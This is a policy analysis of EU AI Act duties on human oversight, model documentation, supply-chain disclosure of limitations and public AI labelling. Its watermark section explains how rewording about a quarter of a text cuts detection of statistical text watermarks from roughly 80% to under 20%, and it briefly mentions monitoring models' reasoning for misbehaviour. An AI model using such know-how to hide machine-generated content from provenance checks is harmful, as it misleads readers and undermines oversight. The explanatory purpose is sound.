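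Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They describe earlier research as contradictory, with some studies finding that people ignore AI and others finding that they follow it blindly, especially when it confirms what they already believe. A manual that warned recruiters only about over-reliance would therefore miss the errors they make when they override good recommendations because of personal preference.

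The failure of the warning is the most important result for documentation, but the way participants were paid may partly explain it. Following either AI would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did, so people in the generic group had a financial incentive to ignore the warning. Real recruiters may face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines.

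The setting was also artificial. Adding up numbers is not much like managing a shop, and the human resources professionals earned an average of €6. They chose between two applicants instead of checking a decision a system had already made, so the experiment does not show what share of errors a reviewer would catch. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, summarises the study as evidence that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim well, at least for choices of this kind. The second is more tentative, though the nationality bias that persisted with the fair AI is some evidence for it.

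### When review makes decisions worse

Whether review helps depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many new ones the reviewer introduces. Take 1,000 decisions by a hiring tool, of which 50 are wrong. A recruiter reviews all of them, catches 40% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 3% of the 950 right ones. (The figures are invented.)

- Errors corrected: 50 × 0.40 = 20, which leaves 30.
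- New errors: 950 × 0.03 = 28.5.
- Errors after review: 30 + 28.5 = 58.5.

The recruiter's review leaves about 58 errors, compared with 50 without it. The recruiter wrongly overturns only 3% of the tool's correct decisions, but there are so many correct decisions that these new errors outnumber the ones the recruiter fixes.

Review reduces the number of errors only when *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns. This condition is harder to meet when the tool is more accurate. For this recruiter, *p* would have to be above 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7%.

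This is where knowing the tool's limitations pays off. Suppose the provider has found that 30 of the 50 errors fall among 100 CVs of a recognisable kind, and the tool marks those CVs. The same recruiter, no more skilled than before, reads only the marked ones:

| | CVs read | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Review of every decision | 1,000 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
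| Review of marked CVs only | 100 | 12 | 2.1 | 40.1 |

At five minutes per CV, reading every CV takes 83 hours and reading only the marked ones takes just over eight. A vague warning about "some users" would produce neither the time saving nor the improvement.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. If the 50 errors are all wrongful rejections and the 28.5 new ones are all unnecessary interviews, a full review gives 20 qualified people their chance but takes up some of the recruiter's time. Many employers, and probably most applicants, would accept that. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's skill stays the same, although someone with 100 CVs to read may well be more careful than someone with 1,000.

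### Whether overseers simply take the blame

Critics of mandatory oversight worry that it gives companies someone to blame. For example, a provider might sell a hiring system with known weaknesses and add a line to the manual about human review. The deployer might then assign that review to a recruiter who has half a minute per file and no realistic way to spot the errors. If the system discriminates, both companies can say that a person was in charge.

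Some features of the Act support this concern. Laux and Ruschemeier describe its division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer's staff have to resist it, at the end of a process they did not design. Because it is so difficult to prove that automation bias influenced a decision, an overseer who blames a mistake on the design of the screen may struggle to show it.

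The usual reply is that oversight fails when companies organise it badly. The opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the human in the loop "needs a real job", and that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later. On this view, the outcome depends on the design of the system, the workload and the overseer's authority. The Act partly supports this by placing the duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the recruiter. If the chain assigns oversight to someone who lacks the time or power to do it, the chain is in breach of Article 26(2).

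The reply is right about where responsibility should lie, but there is less evidence that better organisation is enough. The calculation shows that directing reviewers to the right cases could make a harmful review useful. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not vary workload or authority, so it cannot show how much either would help. It does suggest that overseers lack feedback and enough guidance. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted more help deciding when to override the AI, and were concerned that they were not told whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct.

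Feedback is especially hard to provide in hiring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for designing oversight, works through the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100%. It lists unfair discrimination as the main risk. The outcomes it lists are time-to-hire and the later job performance of the people hired. Neither would reveal a wrongful rejection, because the employer never sees rejected applicants do the job. To find wrongful rejections, an employer would have to interview some of the people its tool had rejected, which costs money and is not expressly required by the Act.

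The critics' description probably fits any deployer that cannot yet show that its reviewers have the time, the authority and a way to learn from their mistakes. The objection is more a reason to test oversight before relying on it than a reason to drop it. Without a reviewer, no one would read the CVs of the applicants with long career gaps before they were rejected.

### Agents that act faster than people can review

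Many AI systems now act as agents, which carry out a series of steps with little or no human involvement. The supermarket chain, for example, might let an agent screen applications and send 600 rejections a minute. If a recruiter needed two minutes to notice a fault and press stop, 1,200 people would already have received the wrong email, even though the stop button worked as Article 14(4)(e) requires.

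It is unclear how far Article 14 permits such a system. Under point (d), overseers must be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". On a strict reading, an agent whose actions become final before anyone can see them would not comply. But the five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and nothing in the article requires a person to approve each action in advance. The draft standard has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible, which suggests that its drafters expect them. Still, the measures must be commensurate with a system's autonomy, so a provider can hardly argue that an agent needs less oversight because it acts on its own.

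The most promising measures slow down only the consequential steps. The agent could rank applicants in seconds but hold every rejection until the next morning, giving the recruiter a night instead of two minutes to intervene. The provider could also limit how many emails the agent sends per hour, or make it stop and ask whenever its rejection rate moves outside a set range. These are among the built-in measures that Article 14(3) describes, and they keep most of the agent's speed. They are less useful where delay itself does harm, as in software that blocks cyberattacks.

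When nobody can intervene in time, people can still review an action afterwards and undo it if it is reversible. An employer, for example, can withdraw a rejection, at least until it has filled the job. But checking a small random sample is a weak safeguard. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors checks 100 actions, the chance of finding at least one error is only about 33% (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). The reviewer would have to check about 750 actions to raise the chance to 95%. However, if the provider has documented that the agent is wrong 10% of the time on a certain type of task, checking 100 actions of that type would give a 98% chance of finding at least one error.

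## General-purpose models and passing known limits down the supply chain

The Lyon company can warn the supermarket chain only about failures it knows of. Some of its hiring tool's failures may come from a language model that another company built, and that developer has probably tested the model far more widely than the Lyon company could. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to pass on part of what it knows. Unlike the rules for hiring tools, this duty already applies to most recent models.

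### What Article 53 requires

Article 53(1)(a), as reproduced by AGORA, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file on the model's training, its testing and "the results of its evaluation". The AI Office and national authorities can request this file. Annex XI lists its minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, training methods and data, and the computing power and energy used to train it.

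Article 53(1)(b) covers the information given to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. This information must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to fulfil their own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII.

None of the eleven items in Annex XII concerns limitations. They cover matters such as the model's tasks, release date and licence, the length of text it accepts, and the type and origin of its data. A developer could supply all eleven without mentioning a single error and still be in breach of Article 53, which requires it to meet both conditions. This is the Lyon company's best argument if its supplier sends a complete form but no warnings. The argument is weaker because the Act does not define a "good understanding".

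The supermarket chain, as a deployer, has no claim under either point.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Most large developers rely on a code of practice to meet these duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The code came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

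A code of practice has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

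The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 53 still binds these companies, but a company that builds on one of their models cannot hold the developer to the Code's more specific promises.

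Under Measure 1.2 of the transparency chapter, a company building on a model can request further information that it needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations. The signatory promises to publish contact details for such requests and to reply, normally within 14 days, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories must document everything listed in the *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the transparency chapter, but they may use another format. Crosses beside each field show who may receive the information. Developers should give downstream companies the information marked for them without waiting for a request, but authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks for particular items and states why it needs them.

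| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates, general architecture, any earlier model it is based on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended *or* restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable *or* unsuitable kinds of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer processed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
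| Tools, hardware and software needed for integration | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Exact | Range | Range |
| Subjects, regions and languages that the data cover | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias or unsuitable sources in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process and the reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Yes | No |

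The form has no field for error rates, test results or known failures. The closest fields cover uses and kinds of system, where a developer could write that the model is unsuitable for medical advice. But both fields offer a choice. In the field on uses, a developer may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, so it can write "translation, programming assistance, customer support" and leave out every warning. The recommended length for the uses field is 200 words.

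Under the form, only authorities receive the description of the training data's languages and regions, though it would help downstream companies find limitations for themselves. If the Lyon company knew that very little of the training data was in Arabic or came from Arabic-speaking countries, it would have a reason to test CVs from those countries. Annex XII does not require the description to be limited to authorities. It calls for information on the data "including" their type, origin and processing, which leaves room for more.

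Even the AI Office gets no test results through the form, although Article 53(1)(a) expressly mentions them. If the developer of an ordinary model filled in every field and did nothing else, it would comply with Measure 1.1 but arguably not with the Act.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, can split the information between two companies. If a company changes a model enough to become the provider of the modified version, its commitments under the transparency chapter cover only the modification. It names the original model in the form, and anyone who wants to know about the original model's weaknesses has to get that information from its developer.

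### What changes for models with systemic risk

The Code's third chapter, on safety and security, applies to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to belong in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

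For these models, Section 2 of Annex XI requires information that the form omits. The technical file must describe the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the methodology for identifying limitations. Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers this additional documentation.

However, the extra documents go to authorities, not to the companies that build on the model. The AI Office could therefore have a detailed account of where a leading model fails, while the Lyon company has only the Annex XII items and whatever its supplier chooses to add. The evaluations under Article 55 also concentrate on systemic risks, so they could miss a tendency to misread dates in a CV, even though it could harm thousands of applicants.

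### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from both documentation duties. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

A company that builds on an exempt model therefore has no right under Article 53 to information about the model's limitations. It can, however, examine the model directly, run it on its own computers and keep a version that nobody will change without notice. This access is a reasonable substitute for a company with a good testing team, but a start-up with three programmers may have the parameters and still not know which languages the model handles badly.

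### One defect on its way to the recruiter

Suppose the model's developer tests how well the model extracts information from documents and finds that it drops 30 of 100 dates in the Islamic calendar. A translated CV might say that an applicant worked at a shop from 1441 to 1444, roughly 2019 to 2023. If the model drops these dates, the hiring tool will register a career gap of about four years, and the tool already rejects too many people with long gaps.

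The developer should tell the Lyon company under Article 53(1)(b), since a company that extracts dates from documents can hardly understand the model's limitations without knowing this. But the form has nowhere to record it. If the developer says nothing, the Lyon company can request information under Measure 1.2, but it would need to ask about calendars, and it would probably do so only if it already suspected a problem.

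If the warning does arrive, each company may shorten it. The developer might write that the model "may be less reliable for dates in other calendars". The Lyon company's manual might then say that accuracy "may be lower for some translated CVs", and the supermarket chain's training course might tell recruiters to "take care with unusual applications". All three statements are true, but the recruiter won't know to compare the dates in the CV with the gap on the screen, which would take half a minute and reveal the error.

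The developer's silence does not excuse the Lyon company from testing its own tool. Testing it on CVs with Islamic dates would reveal the problem without the developer's help. One reason to require the developer to disclose the limitation anyway is efficiency. If 300 companies build document-reading tools on the same model, one sentence from the developer could make 300 separate investigations unnecessary, or warn companies that would never have investigated.

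### "Known limitations and failure modes"

The Digital Omnibus put an explicit duty to disclose limitations into Article 25(2). It applies when one company takes over as the provider of a high-risk AI system from another, for example by changing what the system is for. The first provider must cooperate closely with the new one. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union specifies that, where relevant, this includes:

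- making available enough technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the provider's obligations;
- informing the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes";
- giving the new provider targeted technical access, for instance for testing.

The original Act required only "the necessary information", technical access and other assistance. The new wording would clearly cover the problem with Islamic dates. Unlike Article 13, however, it covers only *known* limitations and not foreseeable ones.

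Providers that clearly rule out high-risk uses can still opt out. In the original text, the opt-out covered only handing over documentation. The amendment extended it to the duty to cooperate, which makes clear that such a provider need not warn the new provider about known failures either. This is hard to justify on safety grounds. If a supermarket chain ignores the prohibition and turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the chain is at fault, but job applicants suffer from a defect that the chatbot company could have briefly described.

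Without the opt-out, a company that sold a writing assistant could have to provide files, staff time and test access to any customer that misused it. That is a reasonable argument for the opt-out, but it applies mainly to the documentation and technical access. Sending a list of known failures takes very little work, so the legislators could have kept that item outside the opt-out.

Article 25(2) also applies when a company puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies one. The original provider of such a system cannot credibly opt out by saying that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system, so it should have to disclose what it knows.

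### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(2) concerns AI systems that already exist as products. The Lyon company licensed a model and built its own system, so Article 25(4) is the relevant provision. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The original text covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Digital Omnibus added suppliers of AI models, which removes any doubt that language model developers are included.

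This paragraph has no opt-out. It also does not mention limitations, so the Lyon company has to negotiate for their disclosure. A useful clause might require the developer to report within ten days any newly discovered failure in reading documents, along with the size of the effect and the model version. A small company that accepts a large developer's standard terms online is unlikely to get such a clause. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, which could help, but the developer would be free to ignore them or refuse to supply companies that build high-risk systems.

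Article 25(4) is hard to apply to open-source models. It exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. Developers of open-source general-purpose models therefore need a written agreement with any company that uses their model in a high-risk system, even though Article 53(2) exempts many of them from documenting their models for downstream companies. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may not know that the Lyon company exists. It is unclear whether the licence could serve as the agreement, and a standard licence that disclaims all responsibility would hardly supply the "necessary information".

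The amendment also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines. Their start dates differ from those of Article 53:

| Who must inform whom | Provision | What the recipient should learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer → Lyon company | Article 53(1)(b) | Enough for a good understanding of the model's limitations | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Model developer → Lyon company | Article 25(4) | Whatever the written agreement specifies | 2 December 2027 |
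| Original provider of a system → new provider | Article 25(2) | Known limitations and failure modes | 2 December 2027 |
| Lyon company → supermarket chain | Article 13 | Circumstances that affect accuracy or create risks | 2 December 2027 |

For high-risk products under Annex I, such as many medical devices, the last three dates become 2 August 2028.

### A test case: the 59% guessing rate

Recent test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, show how these rules might work in practice. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for Astra at maximum effort and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper.

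The 59% figure measures how often the model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly, instead of declining to answer. It is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can score well on knowledge and still guess too often when it lacks the answer.

Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on this model. Patients ask it 10,000 questions a week, and it answers 9,500 correctly. If it guessed on 59% of the other 500, it would give 295 wrong answers and admit ignorance 205 times. With a guessing rate of 10%, it would give only 50 wrong answers. The chatbot would be 95% accurate in both cases, but in one of them nearly six times as many patients would receive false information. (Only the 59% is real.)

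The *Model Documentation Form* could give the medical company the model's release date, licence, size range and a list of intended uses such as "customer support", but it would not include the guessing rate. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it would meet Measure 1.1 by documenting those fields, whatever the guessing rate was.

The general duty in Article 53(1)(b) is more promising. A tendency to guess is a limitation, and a medical company that did not know about it would not have a good understanding of the model. The company could also ask OpenAI under Measure 1.2 and expect a reply within 14 days. It should ask specifically about medicine, since the 59% comes from factual questions on a broad range of topics and may be too high or too low for medical ones. The rate could also change if the company ran the model at lower effort to save money, let it search medical literature or instructed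 it to express uncertainty, so the company would need to test the finished chatbot to find its actual rate.

Scores also depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* explains that version 1.1, which the firm launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. A developer that passed on a guessing rate without the test version and effort setting could lead its customers to think the model guesses more or less often than it does.

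### What a system card adds

Leading laboratories also publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a new model and what risks they found. The Act does not mention system cards, but a developer could use one to provide some of the information that Article 53(1)(b) requires. Anyone can read system cards, including the supermarket chain and its applicants.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers the predecessor of the model in the test case. Its health section includes results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and on simulated conversations about mental health. The next section, on hallucinations, starts on page 19 and ends by page 20. Its only subsection is "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". By comparison, the section on monitorability, meaning whether people can detect misbehaviour by following the model's reasoning, runs for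 more than 25 pages.

This is still more than the form provides. Cases that users have flagged come from real use, so a medical company would learn something from them that it could not learn from a general quiz. But these cases were selected because something seemed wrong, so the company cannot use results on them to estimate how often the model guesses when it cannot answer a question. HealthBench is closer to the company's purpose, though a model can get a good average grade for its health answers and still occasionally invent one.

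OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the same headings on health and hallucinations, which makes comparison easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which appeared on the same day as the 59% figure, goes straight from brief opening sections to the severe risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A laboratory may have good reasons to put those first, but a company answering patients' questions most needs to read about other risks. Article 53 does not require a laboratory to keep a test in its system card from one release to the next.

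### Trade secrets

Developers can object that a detailed account of a model's failures would reveal trade secrets. A list of languages the model handles poorly gives clues about its training data, and a full set of test results shows competitors the product's weaknesses. Article 53(1)(b) of the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and Article 25(5) does the same for disclosures under Article 25(2). Authorities must also keep the information they receive confidential.

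As with the hiring tool's test reports, this is a better reason to withhold methods than results. Any customer can ask the model enough questions to measure how often it guesses, as Artificial Analysis did, so withholding that rate from the medical company protects very little.

Security is sometimes a better reason for withholding information. A developer should not send thousands of customers the exact wording that defeats its safeguards. It can still tell them that the safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations, which is enough for them to limit how long conversations run. It can share more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement.

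The developer makes the first decision about what counts as a secret, and the Lyon company cannot easily challenge a refusal when it does not know what the developer has left out. A request under Measure 1.2 would be more effective if it named a particular measurement, such as the error rate for dates in translated documents, because the developer would then have to explain why that number was confidential.

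### Limits that nobody knew at release

A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to test them all. Users will discover failures that no one anticipated, so a document written at release will soon be incomplete. On this view, expecting developers to describe limitations in advance is unfair, and such a description may falsely reassure customers who rely on it.

The Act requires the information to be kept up to date. Measure 1.1 of the Code repeats this requirement, and signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. These records could later show what a developer had told its customers and when.

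Measure 1.1 requires updates only for relevant changes "in the information contained in the Model Documentation". The form has no field for failures, so a developer could discover that its model drops Islamic dates and still find every field accurate. Article 53(1)(b) is broader, because customers no longer have a good understanding of a model if they have not heard about a serious defect. Neither text sets a deadline for telling existing customers.

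An extra field could fix most of this by listing each known failure with the condition that triggers it, the size of the effect, the model's version and settings, and the date of the test. Developers could keep it short at release and add to it as reports came in. It would not reveal undiscovered failures, and a developer that tested little would have little to enter, so the field should also list the uses and languages the developer tested. The Lyon company would then know that the entry for Arabic was empty because the developer had not tested it.

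## Notices and labels for the public under Article 50

Model documentation and instructions for use go to companies and authorities, so a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash sees neither. The patient is instead informed under Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains four duties to tell the public about AI, all of which now apply.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
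|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The AI is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates or alters text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
| 50(3) | Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | None outside law enforcement |
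| 50(4) | Deployer that makes deepfakes, or publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest | Label the content visibly | Lighter rules for art and satire; reviewed text with an editor responsible for it |

Each duty also has an exception for some law enforcement uses, such as running an undercover AI agent. A police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still identify itself as AI.

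The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the official interpretation of these duties. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would become applicable only after formal adoption in all languages. Formal adoption appears to have followed, because the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted. However, the page gives no adoption date and offers the text in only 23 languages, every official EU language except Romanian. The uncertainty matters little because the guidelines are not binding even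 after adoption.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Under Article 50(1), the Lyon company, as provider, must build the notice into the chatbot that interviews job applicants. The duty covers only direct interaction, so it does not apply when a human recruiter reads out questions that an AI tool suggested, or to the tool that ranks CVs in the background. Article 26(11) will separately require deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but this duty has been postponed.

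The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange with a chatbot to be usually enough. It does not accept a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant" or a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI" as sufficient. Chatbots that give health or financial advice, AI companions and systems that children use are likely to need periodic reminders. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

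AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. If a supermarket chain's agent emails a former employer to check a reference, the employer should learn that an AI wrote the email and is acting for the chain. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will contact people must design it to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely.

No notice is necessary if the AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a test from EU consumer law. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". It exempts a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, an internal assistant for trained staff, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. It does not exempt a lifelike robotic pet or a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a person's.

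The guidelines also deny the exception to systems open to the general public if their users include children or other vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious. This is stricter than the wording of the Act, which refers to a reasonably observant person, and children can reach almost anything on the open internet. A provider might persuade a court to apply the Act's looser standard, but adding a one-line notice to a chat window costs much less than litigation.

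### Cameras that estimate age or mood

Article 50(3) applies to deployers of emotion recognition systems, which infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. It also applies to deployers of biometric categorisation systems, which use such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age.

In one of the Commission's examples, a pop-up tells players before a computer game starts that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. In another, a museum puts a notice at every entrance to a room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The notice only has to tell people that the system is operating. The AI Act does not require the museum to explain why, although data protection law may. Article 50 also gives visitors no right to learn how often the system assigns people to the wrong age group.

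The supermarket chain could not get around the ban on emotion recognition at work by putting up a sign in the staff room.

### Labels on deepfakes and public-interest text

A deepfake, in the Act's definition, is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. Its examples show where it draws the line:

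| Deepfake | Not a deepfake |
|---|---|
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement |
| An image of a product that makes it look better than it is | A real car against an AI-generated background, if the advertisement does not mislead viewers about the car |
| The cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |

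People must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer can disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. If a video is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

Private individuals have no labelling duty. The Commission's list of exempt personal uses includes making deepfakes and sharing them on social media. A platform that only hosts deepfakes is not a deployer either, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to address the risks that such content creates. A deepfake that someone posts as a joke may therefore carry only a hidden mark, even if many people believe it.

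The rule on text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. An AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision needs a label, as does an AI-generated storm warning from a meteorological institute. A fantasy novel needs no label, nor does a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

A publisher can omit the label if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. According to the Commission, the reviewer must at least check the facts; a spell-check or a quick approval is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The public should also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

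This exception is the part of Article 50 most closely related to reliability. If publishers follow the rule, a label on a news article will often mean that nobody checked the facts. But the label only has to disclose that AI produced the text, so few readers will draw that conclusion.

### Origin and reliability

The guidelines do not call for any statement of accuracy, error rates or known failures. They do use "reliability", but to mean how accurately a detector recognises marked content.

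That is odd, because the Commission says Article 50(1) is meant partly to avoid over-reliance and help people "calibrate their trust". A patient using the medical chatbot from the previous section would see the same notice whether the chatbot guessed on 59% or 10% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The notice probably does not have to include more, because the paragraph on what it must contain mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the system. The best argument for requiring more is a passage that rejects notices such as "this system uses LLMs" if they do not explain the system's "function or implications" for the user. A risk of false medical advice is arguably such an implication.

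To guard against fraud and impersonation, people most need to know whether content is AI-generated. An employee who receives a video message that appears to come from the finance director and asks for a transfer needs to know that the video is AI-generated. Knowing the system's error rate would not help. People are also more likely to read a short notice. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often.

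There is little evidence on how readers react to AI labels. In a summary of a Politico article, Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI generated it. This would mean that labels change behaviour, but not necessarily that they improve judgement. Someone who skips every storm warning labelled as AI-generated will miss the true ones along with the false ones, because the label is the same on both.

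Warnings about AI can also fail to change behaviour, as happened in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment. The result may not apply to the public, because the professionals in the experiment had money at stake and the public usually does not. It is still a reason to doubt that a notice with even less information would correct over-reliance.

Providers are free to add a sentence on limitations. EU consumer law may sometimes require one, since it prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics.

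### How the hidden marks work

Article 50(2) requires providers both to mark their output and to make a means of detection available. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, but not source code, single words or messages that only machines read.

Images and other files can carry signed metadata that records where they came from. The usual format is C2PA, an open industry standard. Anyone can remove this metadata by taking a screenshot.

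Text has no such place for a label, so providers use a statistical watermark. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, and the watermark slightly favours some of them according to a secret key. A detector with the key checks whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. Anthropic's version adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user, according to Uuk. Some critics argue that influencing word choice must make the writing worse, but Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says quality suffers only in very short texts. The threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is longer than most social media posts.

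Editing makes the watermark much harder to detect. In OpenAI's tests, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages with a target of 1% false positives, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

A simplified watermark, which may differ from OpenAI's design, shows why the drop is so steep. Suppose the key favours half of all possible words at each step, and the two preceding words determine which half.

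- In 200 words of human text, about 100 will be favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A detector that flags texts with at least 117 will wrongly flag about 1% of them.
- If the model picks favoured words 61% of the time, its texts contain 122 on average, and the detector catches about 79%.
- Someone then changes a quarter of the words at random. A word still carries the signal only if it and the two words before it are unchanged, and the chance of that is 0.75³, or 42%. The surplus of 22 favoured words shrinks to about 9, and the detector catches only about 15%.

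This detector works much better on longer texts. With the same edits, it would still catch about 73% of 1,000-word texts. The watermark is therefore more useful for long articles than for short posts or product reviews.

Detectors also flag some human writing. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 short letters, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would flag 80 of those and 9 of the 900 human ones. If the senders had changed a quarter of the words, it would flag 17 AI letters and the same 9 human ones, so about a third of the flagged letters would be human-written. Each company's detector detects only that company's mark, so a newspaper might run several. Six detectors, each with an independent 1% false positive rate, would flag about 6% of the human letters (1 − 0.99⁶), or 53 letters.

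### What a mark does and does not prove

The guidelines exempt grammar correction and translation from marking, but not summarising. A watermark that the model applies to everything it writes will also mark the exempt text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release could carry an AI watermark even if a press officer used Claude only to tidy it up or translate it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, contrasts this with a fully AI-written article, which can appear without a visible label. Both results are lawful. Providers may mark edited text even though they don't have to, and the article can go unlabelled only if a person has properly reviewed it.

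Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges these limits. A detected mark shows that Claude may have processed a text, but Claude may not be its original author. A missing mark does not show that a person wrote the text, because the text might be short, heavily edited or the work of an unmarked model. Neither result shows whether the text is true. A university that disciplined a student based on a watermark alone would be misusing it.

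### The Code of Practice and the amended Article 50(7)

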